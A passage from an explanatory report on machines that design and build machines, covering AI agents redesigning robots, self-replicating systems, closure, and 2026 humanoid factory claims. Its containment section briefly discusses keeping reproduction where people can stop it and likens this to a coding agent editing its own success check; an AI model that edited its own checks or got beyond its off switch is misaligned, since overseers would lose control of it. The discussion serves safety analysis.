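| | Attempts | Passed in simulation | Crossed for real | Crossed for real after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 37 |
| Level 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 25 |
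| Level 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | – |

Nehme and colleagues report real success as a share of the robots that passed in simulation. On that basis, 66% (57 of 86) crossed the real course before any redesign. At levels 1 and 2, 73% (49 of 67) crossed, and redesign raised this to 93% (62 of 67). As a share of all attempts, 48% of the agents' robots crossed before any redesign, and only 20% did at level 3. The agents may be slightly more capable than these last two figures suggest, because nobody built the designs that failed in simulation and a few of them might have worked.

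A robot counted as crossing if it reached the goal in any of up to three tries. This rule is lenient, since a robot that crosses one time in three would pass about 70% of the time. But it seems to have made little difference at levels 1 and 2, where 68% of individual tries and 73% of robots succeeded. Most robots evidently either crossed fairly reliably or didn't cross at all.

### One robot, redesigned

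At level 2 of the bumps, Opus 5.5 had designed a robot with spoked wheels that crossed easily in simulation. On the real course the wheels reached a ridge and spun. The redesign went as follows:

1. The agent received the films in a fresh session, with a tool that showed the real and simulated runs at the same moment. Before running any new simulation, it had to record what happened when, which part was involved, and whether the fault lay in the design, the simulator or the assembly.
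2. It decided that hard plastic slid more easily on the bumps than the simulator assumed, and lowered the friction coefficient from 0.387 to 0.30. On a slope of that material, a plastic block would start to slide at about 17° instead of 21°.
3. An automatic check accepted the change because the old robot now failed in simulation as it had on film. The rules allowed at most two changed parameters, one new one and 150 lines of code, and nothing specific to that course or design.
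4. The agent designed a new robot with rimless spoked wheels that step over the ridges, driven through worm gears, which trade speed for turning force. The design had to pass the usual test and at least three of five further runs with varied motor strength, starting position and uncertain parameters.
5. People built the new robot, and it crossed.

The friction figure is a plausible explanation rather than a measurement, because film does not record forces and a weaker motor in the simulator might also have made the old robot fail. The researchers did not check each correction against other filmed runs. They think most of the benefit came from redesigning after watching the failure, but they did not test how much the corrections added beyond that.

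Agents fixed 13 of the 18 failures at levels 1 and 2 in this way. They usually replaced the mechanism if the robot had got stuck partway across, and adjusted it if the robot had barely started. Some of the 13 fixes may have involved luck, because each redesign also got a fresh build and up to three more tries. Rebuilding and rerunning the old designs would have shown how many failures came from poor assembly. Still, luck probably doesn't explain most of the fixes, because robots passed or failed consistently from one try to the next.

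The new robots also attempted the course that the old ones had failed. The 93% figure therefore measures how well agents recover from a failure they have seen, and the 73% figure better indicates how a new design would perform.

### The work that people did

The researchers built 135 robots by hand from about 13,000 pieces. Of the robots, 26 helped to improve the simulator, 87 came from the main tasks, 18 were redesigns and 4 were meant for every obstacle. The researchers estimate that the work took 240 hours, including repairs and filming but not roughly 106 hours of printing. They based the estimate on timings from one 125-piece robot, at 43 seconds per piece plus half an hour for each course. People also made the courses, took the measurements and judged the films.

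Over the same period the agents ran 16,427 simulations, about 120 for every robot built. More than two thirds of these went into making robots lighter or faster, and nobody built the resulting designs. Because the agents had no reason to make assembly easy, their designs often had more pieces than necessary. The median passing robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the design with the fewest for the same task, and would take about 80 minutes to assemble.

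Researchers in this field have long used toy bricks. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes early work in which Lund evolved robots and built their bodies from LEGO. Bricks suit these experiments because they are ready-made, fit together on a regular grid and can be taken apart afterwards. Like von Neumann's reservoir of floating parts, RoboBuilder's box supplies the parts without addressing how they are made. Designing a robot in steel would add the work of making the gears and housings, and a failed test could set the work back by weeks rather than an afternoon. Industrial evidence is needed to judge how far AI shortens that kind of redesign.

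Practical machines also have to meet several requirements at once, and the agents struggled with this. Every agent passed nine or ten of the easiest obstacles with separate robots, but no single robot crossed more than six, either in simulation or in reality. The bumps require high clearance, the bridge a narrow body, the wall a long reach and the rope a light frame that hangs from above. When specialist agents each worked on one obstacle and another agent combined their robots, the best versions crossed seven in simulation. The researchers ran each version only once, so an improvement of one obstacle could be due to chance.

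### Better robots from the same designer

A robot that crosses the bumps is a successor in the full sense, because its design draws on film of its predecessor's performance. But the robots don't design their successors themselves. As in ENPIRE, a commercial language model does, and the robots do nothing to improve it. Replacing Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 would raise passes in simulation from 16 to 24 out of 30, but that gain would come from outside the loop of designing and testing robots.

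The agents' one way to learn from their work was a page of lessons that they wrote after each task and received again at the next level. In a partial test at level 2, Sonnet 5.5 passed 4 of 10 tasks with the notes and 3 without, and GPT-6 Astra passed 7 of 8 with them and 6 without. At level 3, Sonnet 5.5 passed 2 of 10 with them and 3 without. Any benefit was too small to detect with so few tasks.

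The improved simulator is a more promising case. It is part of the improvement procedure because it is used to choose which designs to build, and an agent revised it using results from real machines. After the revision, 57 of 86 designs held up, compared with none of the first 15. The researchers compared different batches of designs rather than giving agents the old and new simulators for the same tasks, with the same budget, and building the resulting designs. Even so, the size of the improvement leaves little doubt that the new simulator helped.

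Even so, this was one round of improvement, and people took the measurements. Nothing suggests that a better simulator made Opus 5.5 better at correcting simulators. The later corrections did not accumulate, because each agent used its edited copy of the simulator for a single redesign, and the correction after the next failure started again from the shared version. Nehme and colleagues propose a single simulator that learns from every failure, and a robot that builds and tests the designs. People assembled every robot in RoboBuilder, though machines have built other machines in a few laboratory experiments.

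## Laboratory machines that build other machines

Some laboratory machines build a variety of robots unlike themselves and use test results to decide what to build next. Others assemble copies of themselves from parts that people supply. A machine that redesigned its own successors would have to build something at least as capable as itself and also change the design. None of the machines described below did both.

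### The mother robot

*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes an industrial robot arm that built and tested small crawling robots. The team, from Zurich and Cambridge, called the arm a "mother robot". It used a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle to build each crawler from one to five cubes. The active cubes were 6 cm across and held a battery, a radio link and a motor that swung one face back and forth. The passive cubes were 3 cm wooden blocks.

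One generation went as follows:

1. A computer reads a crawler's genome, which has one gene per cube. Each gene gives the steps for adding that cube: how to turn the unfinished crawler, which kind of cube to pick up, how to turn it and where to glue it. It also sets the size and timing of the motor's swing.
2. The arm carries out these steps and moves the finished crawler to a test area.
3. The computer starts the motors by radio, and an overhead camera records how far the crawler gets in four or eight seconds. Its speed is its score.
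4. After ten crawlers, the fastest go through to the next generation unchanged, and the program fills the other places by mutating and recombining genomes in the usual way.

The genome has the same two uses as the description in von Neumann's constructor, since the arm follows it as instructions and the program copies it as data. The team scored the crawlers without a simulator, so the search had no simulated physics to exploit. This also limited each of the five experiments to only 100 designs, far fewer than Lipson and Pollack's simulated evolution tested.

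Speed still rose in all five experiments. The figures are averages for the three fastest crawlers in a generation:

| Experiment | First generation | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s |
| Carpet | 1.3 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s |
| Carpet, motor settings fixed | 3.1 cm/s | 6.2 cm/s |
| Soft foam | 2.8 cm/s | 6.7 cm/s |
| Soft foam, motor settings fixed, people helping with assembly | 5.0 cm/s | 7.2 cm/s |

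The third experiment reveals the most about body design, because the motor settings were fixed and the doubling in speed had to come from the arrangement of the cubes. The last experiment started at a high speed because it began with good designs from the earlier ones. Each experiment ran only once, and the measurements were so noisy that even the best crawlers' scores varied a good deal between generations. But gains of more than 40% in all five runs would be very unlikely if selection had no effect.

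Iida later wrote that the mother could make its "children" without human intervention, which is roughly true of the assembly but not of the whole cycle. Assembly succeeded in about 96% of trials, but people took the crawlers apart after testing and cleaned the glue off the cubes. In the last experiment, an operator also steadied crawlers that would have toppled during assembly, and people disabled motors that might have hit a neighbouring cube.

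In the four experiments without that help, one type of body took over after several generations, whereas with it the search was still finding new kinds of successful body at the end. The arm could lift only 550 g, which allowed at most three motorised cubes, and it could add a cube only to the top of a freestanding structure. Brodbeck and colleagues sampled 1.25 million random genomes on a computer and found that removing such limits would greatly widen the range of possible bodies. The builder's abilities therefore limited what could evolve, and the experiment had no way to improve the builder.

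The mother robot never made another mother, and Iida describes the children as "too simple and restricted to become mothers themselves". In von Neumann's terms, the product F improved over ten generations, while the constructor, copier and controller stayed as people had made them.

### From glued cubes to printed bodies

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE) set out in 2018 to evolve robots for unknown or extreme environments (Robohub, *Autonomous robot evolution*, 2018). Its robots were much harder for a machine to build. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a 3D-printed plastic "skeleton", whose shape can vary freely within the printer's limits, and ready-made "organs" that clip onto it. The head organ holds the computer and battery, and the others are wheels, joints, sensors and a simple castor.

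An early version of the fabricator relied on people between steps. In the demonstration Winfield (2019) describes, someone carried the skeleton from the printer to the assembly area, the arm inserted the organs and connected the cables, and someone then added the wheels. The engineers later found ways for the arm to work without this help. The arm now pushes the head into the skeleton while the skeleton is still stuck to the printer, then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton free. It places the skeleton on a stand, clips on the other organs, and plugs a coiled cable from each one into the head.

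In a test of 20 builds, the fabricator completed 11. Four failed because the gripper missed a component, usually one that a person had placed slightly out of position, and three because a cable did not connect. The assembly fixture caused one failure and a communication fault caused another. The arm worked without a camera, so it could not detect a missing part and would continue to the next step. The project's engineers concluded that a person still has to watch the builds.

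Assembling the organs and cables took only three to six minutes. Printing a skeleton took about four hours on average, and the printer then had to cool for about 25 minutes before the arm could remove the skeleton. One thousand designs is very few for an evolutionary search, but the engineers estimated that building that many robots would take 23 months at two a day. A pair of fabricators making twelve a day would need about four months.

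To save building time, the project combined simulated and physical evolution. Each round produced 500 simulated designs, from which the program selected five to build. The real robots explored a tiled floor and were scored on the share of tiles they visited, and the best ones seeded the next round of simulation. Over four rounds and 20 robots, the results improved unevenly, rising after the first round and dropping after the second. The project showed that real tests can shape new designs, but 20 robots are too few to show whether the improvement would last.

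Angus and colleagues present the project as a source of lessons rather than a successful system for others to copy. Many evolved designs were impossible to print or assemble. Others would have overloaded the battery, because motors draw a surge of current when they start, and the robot's computer resets if the voltage drops too far. Filtering out or repairing these designs made the population less varied, and the remaining variety was poorly matched to the target environment. A more flexible printer did not give evolution the freedom the team expected, because the cables and power supply now limited the designs.

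*Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) uses the term "second order engineering" for building a system that builds the robots. The paper presents this as a long-term vision, but the term also describes the division of labour in ARE, where evolution shaped the robots and engineers worked on everything that made evolution possible.

In *AutoFac*, Nitschke and Howard (2021) propose automating much more of the process. Their factory would land on another planet or the seabed with a stock of materials. It would design robots, make them, send them out to explore, use their data to correct its simulator, and recycle returning robots into new ones, perhaps for years. Nitschke and Howard stress that experiments have demonstrated the prerequisite technologies, citing the mother robot as one example, but they report no working factory. Between them, the mother robot and ARE covered design, assembly and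 physical testing, and ARE also printed part of the body. A person still had to recycle the mother robot's glue-covered cubes, and neither system made a motor or a circuit board.

### Machines that copy themselves

A machine can copy itself more easily if its parts are already complicated. In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) presented a tower of four motorised cubes that could build another tower like itself. Each cube is split diagonally into two halves that can swivel against each other, and has electromagnets for gripping its neighbours. The tower bends to pick up cubes from a feeding station and puts them down one at a time. Once the copy is partly built, it bends too and helps to complete itself. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, the process took two and a half minutes.

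Every cube contained the instructions for the whole procedure because people had programmed them in, whereas von Neumann's machine has to copy its description for its offspring. Weiss reported that the movements were a fixed sequence of rotations and that the researchers placed the new cubes within the robot's reach. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can assemble a copy of itself, but the robot did not make its parts or copy its instructions, and its design had no way to change.

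Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own plastic parts. An early model could make about half of its parts, not counting fasteners. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled the printer by hand. The project estimated that about 4,500 machines existed within two and a half years. Users improved the printers by changing the designs, sharing the files and printing the new parts on their old machines. RepRap had by far the most descendants and the most useful improvements of any machine in this section, but people did all of the designing.

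*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) reported that swimming balls of frog cells can build new swimming balls from loose cells. The researchers took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells, popularly known as xenobots, which grow tiny beating hairs and swim. They put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and a pile of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into a new swimming ball. Dishes with loose cells but no swimmers produced no offspring, so the cells weren't clumping by themselves.

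The offspring were smaller in each generation, and soon they were too small to swim. Four of the five trials stopped after one generation and the other after two. An evolutionary search in a simulator then suggested that a C-shaped parent would collect bigger piles. The researchers sculpted parents in this shape by hand and ran three trials, which lasted three generations on average and four at most. This was an improvement, though based on very few trials.

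But the offspring of the C-shaped parents were ordinary balls. Like the technician's filed-down fingertip, the C shape was a change to one finished body and was not inherited. Starting with C-shaped parents delayed the line's decline, but later generations could not build on the improvement.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow by taking in new modules. Each module is a motorised bar that extends from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnet at each end. In the main demonstration, six bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into one flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge and, leaning on an obstacle, folded up into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

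A person at a keyboard controlled all of these physical experiments, either bar by bar or by starting prepared scripts. Folding was the hardest part. Over 37 attempts, the team moved the obstacle, flattened the carpet and made other changes to the course, while the operator learned to steer. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

The researchers report that the seventh bar made the tetrahedron more than 66.5% faster down a 10° slope. With the bar, the robot covered less ground in each crawling cycle, about 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27, but a cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36, so the gain in speed came entirely from the shorter cycle. The robot with the bar was also far less consistent, and the comparison leaves out stretches in which a robot got stuck or left the course. The larger body allowed a new and faster gait, which is a fair example of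 a robot gaining an ability from extra parts, although the knowledge of how to use them came from people.

Wyder and colleagues suggest that the bars could grow on their own even if they moved at random. Of 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, 44.3% produced the flat shape and none produced the tetrahedron. A practised operator could fold a tetrahedron, but that is little evidence of how often random movement would produce one.

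In another experiment, one robot helped to make another. The helper, a tetrahedron with a stick, stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the middle of a flat arrangement of bars until the bars below could connect. Once the team had settled on a set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The helper had seven bars and the new robot had six, so the new robot was not an exact copy.

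| | Supplied ready-made | Work people did during the process | Change in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying cubes | Programmed cubes with motors, power from the floor | Restocked the feeding stations | None |
| RepRap | Motors, electronics, rods, raw plastic | Assembled every printer | Large improvements, all by people |
| Xenobots | Living stem cells | Sculpted C-shaped parents, moved offspring to new dishes | Better parent shape from a computer search, not inherited |
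| Robot metabolism | Bars with motors, batteries and magnets | Steered the robots, adjusted the course | More capable bodies, in shapes people had planned |

### Closure

None of these machines could spread by itself because, as the second column of the table shows, their closure (the share of their needs that they supply themselves) was far from complete. The cubes did all of their own assembly from supplied parts, and RepRap made many of its own parts but did none of the assembly. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) points out that self-replicating robots still depend on supplied resources that they can't produce from the ground up, and regards this as the main difference between such robots and an organism, which continually makes its own parts.

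A single percentage for closure can be misleading. Suppose a 100 kg machine makes its own frame, housings, gears and brackets, which total 90 kg, and assembles them without help, but can't make the motors and chips that account for the other 10 kg. Its closure is 90% by mass, but it can't produce any working copies unless motors and chips are delivered.

If the machine starts with a crate of 50 sets of motors and chips, and every machine builds one copy a month, there are 32 machines after five months and 31 sets are gone. In the sixth month the remaining 19 sets bring the total to 51, and then growth stops, however much metal and sunlight is available. If a supplier delivers ten sets a month from then on, the population grows by ten a month, whether there are 51 machines or 5,000. The supply of parts that the machines can't make limits how fast the population grows.

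Suppose the designers now enable the machine to make the motor housings. Closure rises to 93%, but each copy still needs a bought motor. The percentage also depends on what one measures. If the motors and chips account for 70% of the machine's cost, the same machine has 30% closure by cost.

Mass is still the right measure for some purposes, such as shipping machines to the Moon. Fifty complete machines would weigh 5,000 kg, but their motors and chips alone would weigh 500 kg. That saving was a large part of the appeal of the self-copying lunar factory that a NASA summer study sketched in 1980.

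The study's starting package, or "seed", would weigh about 100 tonnes and take about a year to reproduce. Robots would first pave a site with melted lunar rock. Others would dig up soil and bring it to a chemical plant, which would separate it into usable elements. A fabrication section would turn these into parts, and an assembly section would turn the parts into more robots and more of the factory. Sunlight would power the whole system. For the designers, closure required the factory to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

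Studies of space manufacturing from the same period estimated achievable closure at 90–96%. The remainder, called "vitamin parts", would have to come from Earth. It included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, the same parts that stop the imaginary machine above. Because these parts are light, importing them costs little compared with importing everything.

The last few percent are hard because they require extra equipment that isn't included in the mass figure. To make its own chips, the factory would need equipment for purifying silicon, printing circuits and keeping out dust. It would also have to make that equipment, and whatever is needed to make it, so each step towards closure adds to the list of things the factory must copy. A simpler machine has a shorter list, so designing robots with cruder electronics may be more promising than shrinking a chip plant.

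NASA's lunar factory remained a paper design. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) describes a more recent attempt, centered on 3D printing, to develop a self-replicating machine from lunar material. Physical self-replication is still a goal in the paper's conclusions, which state that productivity may grow exponentially "if we can implement" it.

### Keeping reproduction where people can stop it

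Machines that reproduced without help could multiply out of control, and researchers on robot evolution have discussed this danger well ahead of the technology. *Robot Evolution* (2021), a paper on the ethical concerns, treats it as one of the main risks. Researchers commonly propose allowing reproduction only in a central facility. Robots working elsewhere could report how well they were doing, and the facility could use their genomes for the next generation, but the robots would carry no equipment for building offspring. People would stop the process by shutting down the facility.

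The mother robot and ARE's fabricator already have this layout, in ARE's case if only because a robot on wheels can't carry a 3D printer and an assembly arm. Iida is too confident in arguing, on more general grounds, that evolving robots "will always be" within human control because engineers build technology up piece by piece and understand how it works. The crawlers were under control because they were a few glued cubes that couldn't make anything, and the same article expects that robots built by a mother robot may one day build others themselves.

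A central facility protects well against uncontrolled growth in the number of robots. If robots outside develop a fault or an unexpected trait, operators can stop production by switching off the printers. They can also check designs before building them and test robots before release, which could catch some harmful changes that evolution would otherwise pass on.

Closing the facility does much less about robots that have already left it. A dangerous robot would still be dangerous, so each one would need its own way to be stopped. People could also build a second facility. RepRap's files were public and its other parts were easy to buy, so closing the laboratory in Bath would not have stopped people from making more printers. The off switch has to stay out of the system's reach, for much the same reason that a coding agent shouldn't be able to edit its own success check.

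Containment also conflicts with the reasons for wanting such machines. AutoFac is attractive because it could run for years on another planet without people. Such a facility would be far from anyone who might want to switch it off, and the more of its own parts it could make, the less it would depend on deliveries that people could withhold.

At present, the main limit on these machines is their low closure, meaning that they make few of their own parts. The cubes stop when the feeding stations are empty, and Kriegman and colleagues note that withholding loose cells halts the xenobots. A robot that could assemble itself entirely would still stop when it ran out of motors and chips, which come from commercial factories. A few of these factories now report using robots to build robots.

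## Factory reports of robots building robots

FANUC, a Japanese company that makes factory robots and machine controls, has used robot arms to help make robot arms since the early 1980s. The usual figures come from a 2003 article in the magazine Business 2.0, which reported that robots at the company's site near Mount Fuji built about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. For a 30-day run at that rate, somebody would have had to stock parts for 1,500 robots beforehand. The line would stop when the parts ran out, as the self-copying cubes would.

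Robot arms suit this work because a factory can present each part in the same place and position thousands of times. An arm can then load a machine tool or drive a screw by repeating a programmed movement. People set up and maintain the equipment and fix faults. FANUC makes its own motors and controllers, so its closure is fairly high for a robot maker, but it still buys chips and many other parts, and its engineers design each new model. The company made its millionth robot in 2023. Over the four decades to then, its output grew with customers' orders, like any manufacturer's, even though robots were helping to build robots the whole time.

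The claims that drew attention in 2026 concern humanoids, robots with arms, hands and a roughly human shape. In principle, a humanoid could switch jobs without needing a new production line, unlike a bolted-down arm. This flexibility would be important for machines that build their successors, because each new design changes the work.

### UBTech's plant in Liuzhou

The Chinese company UBTech opened a humanoid factory in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, which it describes as using robots to build robots. 张 and 刘 (2026) report for Shenzhen News, in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, that its Cruzr humanoids take boxes off pallets, stack them, load materials and carry them around the plant, using 3D vision to cope with boxes that have shifted.

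Final assembly relies on other machines. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays the company's announcement, mentions collaborative arms (light robot arms that can work close to people), driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator usually bears the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place, so people probably still do a good deal of the assembly. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds, and a dedicated system feeds them, sets the torque and records the result.

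The humanoids therefore have a supporting role, and Kanchwala likewise describes the plant's robots as assisting with manufacturing, testing and storage. A crew with pallet trucks could probably take over the Cruzrs' work within a day. The arms and people who fit the joints would be much harder to replace, and UBTech does not claim that its humanoids can replace them.

UBTech's description of production starts with boxes of parts and leaves out who made the motors and chips. The German company Siemens helped plan the plant and worked with UBTech to develop the software that schedules the work and tracks every robot's parts. The line can switch quickly between models, which should make new ones cheaper to introduce, but UBTech's engineers still design them.

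The plant's two headline figures, one robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year, describe its planned output. They are consistent if the plant runs one eight-hour shift a day. At one robot every ten minutes, it would make 12,000 in 250 working days without stoppages, which leaves some room for delays. Running around the clock all year at the same rate, it would make more than 52,000.

Each robot takes much longer than ten minutes to produce. Testing alone takes more than four hours, so at the full pace of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 robots would be in testing at any moment.

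Some coverage reported the plan as an achievement. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reported that a robot "can" roll off the line every ten minutes. Two days later, Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reported that one does. The plant had been open for three days by then, far too short a time to establish a sustained rate.

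Sales give a better idea of the present scale. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). That was about twenty times as many as a year earlier, but at its design pace the new line could build 921 robots in about 19 eight-hour shifts. Even if its robots get better at carrying boxes, the plant will need many more customers to run near capacity.

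UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in total in the same six months, and only about 6% were full-size, which matters when interpreting national totals. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), the head of an industry body puts China's shipments for the half-year at more than 40,000, or 97% of the world's. The same article describes the robots' factory work as taking place on trial lines, so the shipment total is not a count of robots working in factories.

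### How far to trust a company's account

A company's announcement is decent evidence that a plant exists, and of its equipment and planned production rate. Sales figures in the accounts of a listed company such as UBTech are stronger evidence, because publishing false ones can have legal consequences. An announcement is much weaker evidence of how well the robots work. UBTech supplied all the photographs in 张 and 刘's report, and a photograph of a Cruzr lifting a box doesn't show how often the robot drops boxes or needs human help.

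Outsiders could best judge how far robots build robots at Liuzhou from the hours of human labour in each finished robot, before and after the Cruzrs arrived. It would also help to know how often people had to step in and how many robots passed testing each week. UBTech presumably has all of these records, since its software tracks every part and screw. They would cover only production of the current model, so evidence that the factory's robots were making their successors better would have to come from the design office.

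### XPENG, Agile Robots and Figure

In October 2026, Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) reported that the Chinese carmaker XPENG had begun automated production of its IRON humanoid. The factory could be the first only under a much narrower definition, because FANUC was using robots to make robots more than forty years earlier and UBTech had opened its plant the month before. Automated production also does not show that an IRON can help build another IRON, since the line may have used only the kind of automated arms that have long welded and painted cars. XPENG designs its own AI chips, which is unusual for a robot maker, but like most chip designers it leaves the manufacturing to other companies.

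Agile Robots, a German company that grew out of aerospace research, has a more modest and believable division of labour. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, describes production lines at its Munich factory where robots assemble other robots, including the company's Agile ONE humanoid. People still build the hands and do the final assembly. These are probably the hardest steps to automate, since a hand fits many joints, sensors and wires into a small space, and slight errors in earlier parts show up together in final assembly. The company also relies on what Koetsier calls "Chinese supply chain speed", so at least some of its components or materials come from well beyond Munich.

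Koetsier reports that Agile Robots has installed more than 20,000 automation systems in factories and aims to ship thousands of units in 2026. The first number covers automation systems in general, and the second is a target, so neither shows how many humanoids customers have received.

In March 2025, the American company Figure said the first line at its BotQ factory could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. That number was again a capacity, not a count of robots built. Figure also said it planned to use its own humanoids on the line, including to move materials. It chose to assemble important modules itself, such as actuators (the motor units that drive the joints), hands and batteries, but it still needed outside suppliers for the components inside them. Better evidence about Figure's robots comes from a car factory, where another company has a reason to notice if they are slow.

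### How humanoids compare with human workers

BMW has tried Figure's humanoids at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they move components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics manager there, told the New York Times that "they're still slower than humans", although development was moving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) repeats the remark. It includes no figure, but it is still some evidence, because BMW was the customer and had little to gain by making the robots sound worse than they were.

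In November 2025, Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in an earlier job at the same plant. They ran for about 1,250 hours, which averages one part every 50 seconds. Without a human time for the same station, this average does not show how much slower the robots were than people. Part of the 50 seconds may also have been spent waiting for the rest of the line.

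UBTech has provided the closest thing to a measured comparison. In January 2026 Michael Tam, its chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the company's Walker S2 robots were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The figure is an executive's summary with no published method, but it is unflattering for a seller to admit. It predates the Liuzhou plant, and the robots may have improved since.

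A slow robot can still be worth having if it works long hours. A humanoid working at 40% of a person's pace for 20 hours a day does as much as one person in an eight-hour shift. But if someone has to free it when it gets stuck, the comparison should include that person's time. A useful trial would give people and robots the same parts and station for several weeks, rather than a short race, and count correct placements, stoppages, repairs and minutes of human help.

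Humanoid robots compete with simpler machines as well as people. Ben Armstrong of MIT calls humanoids a possible "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that makes factory robots, leaves out legs because every extra joint needs its own motor and gearbox. Scaringe sells a rival product, but his argument is sound for flat factory floors. It is even stronger for a robot meant to build copies of itself, because the robot would also have to make each extra joint.

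Carmakers have found similar jobs for humanoids. Mercedes is testing them for sorting and handling components, and Hyundai plans to have them organise parts for human assembly workers. Together with the trolleys at BMW and the pallets at Liuzhou, these uses suggest that companies currently trust humanoids more to bring parts to an assembly line than to put the parts together.

### Optimus and the von Neumann machine

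Elon Musk has made the boldest claim of this kind, predicting in a post on X that Tesla's Optimus humanoid would become the first von Neumann machine and could set up a whole civilization, unaided, on any suitable planet (Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet*). This goes well beyond the constructor that von Neumann described, which drew finished parts from a reservoir. A robot that landed on an empty planet would need almost complete closure, including the equipment to find ore, refine it, and make motors and chips from it.

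Optimus depends heavily on factories that other people built. It has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk warned in April 2026 that production would move only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest" of them (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026). Even if each part had a 99.99% chance of being available in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that all 10,000 would be available is only about 37%.

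Few of these parts existed before. On a Tesla earnings call, Musk said that a new electric car can use existing suppliers for wheels, glass and mirrors, whereas for Optimus the company had to build a whole supply chain or make the parts itself. Tesla makes a great many of them itself, which raises its closure as a company, but Tesla's staff make those parts on Tesla's machines, and Optimus does not. Zhou (2026) reports in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* that Tesla has also been looking to Chinese suppliers.

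Production has in fact grown quickly. In *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), the news site Electrek summarised a report by The Information, which covers technology companies. The table combines its numbers with Tesla's plan for the line in Fremont, California:

| Period | Optimus robots per week | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | A few dozen | Reported output in small-batch testing |
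| August 2026 | Several hundred | Reported output |
| End of 2026 | More than 1,000 | Managers' target for the line's capability |
| Late 2027 at the earliest | About 20,000 | Full rate of a line designed for a million a year |

The last row explains why two news reports seem to contradict each other. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) also says in its headline that Optimus production "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week". But in December CNN reported, in an article that KSL ran as *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, that there were not enough chips and parts available for wide-scale production.

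The 20,000 figure is roughly a million divided by the number of weeks in a year. On the October earnings call, Musk said that most of the line was in place but that reaching its full rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). CNN's account is consistent with these facts, but TechRadar's headline makes a distant target seem close. If "several hundred" means 500, August's output was 2.5% of the target. In its third-quarter update, Tesla called the stage an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*).

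Tesla has also found it easier to build the robots than to find work for them. Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. By September some were working there, but only in supervised areas and on specific programmed tasks. Tesla used most of the rest internally for testing, training and data collection. It moved workers and engineers from its car lines to the robot programme, so building Optimus was, if anything, taking up more human labour. Tesla was not yet building the version it intends to sell.

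Hands are a particular problem for a robot meant to build things. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin does not heal. Musk also wants to be sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. For self-replication, durability matters as much as skill. If a robot took two months to build another and its hands lasted one month, it would use up two pairs of hands for every new robot, and someone would have to make those too.

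By December, according to KSL, Musk expected Tesla to be making "a very useful robot" in large numbers by about the fourth quarter of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), Tesla's new AI5 chip, which it plans to put in Optimus, should enter production in the second quarter of 2027. Outside customers should receive their first robots around the end of 2027. Musk's dates deserve some discount, since Tesla entirely missed its 2025 forecast of roughly 10,000 robots. Even if Tesla meets every date, it will be mass-producing a robot that people designed, built largely from parts that other machines made. The von Neumann claim is a prediction about some later machine, and Tesla's present production is hardly evidence for it either way.

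### Unitree's "self-evolving" robots

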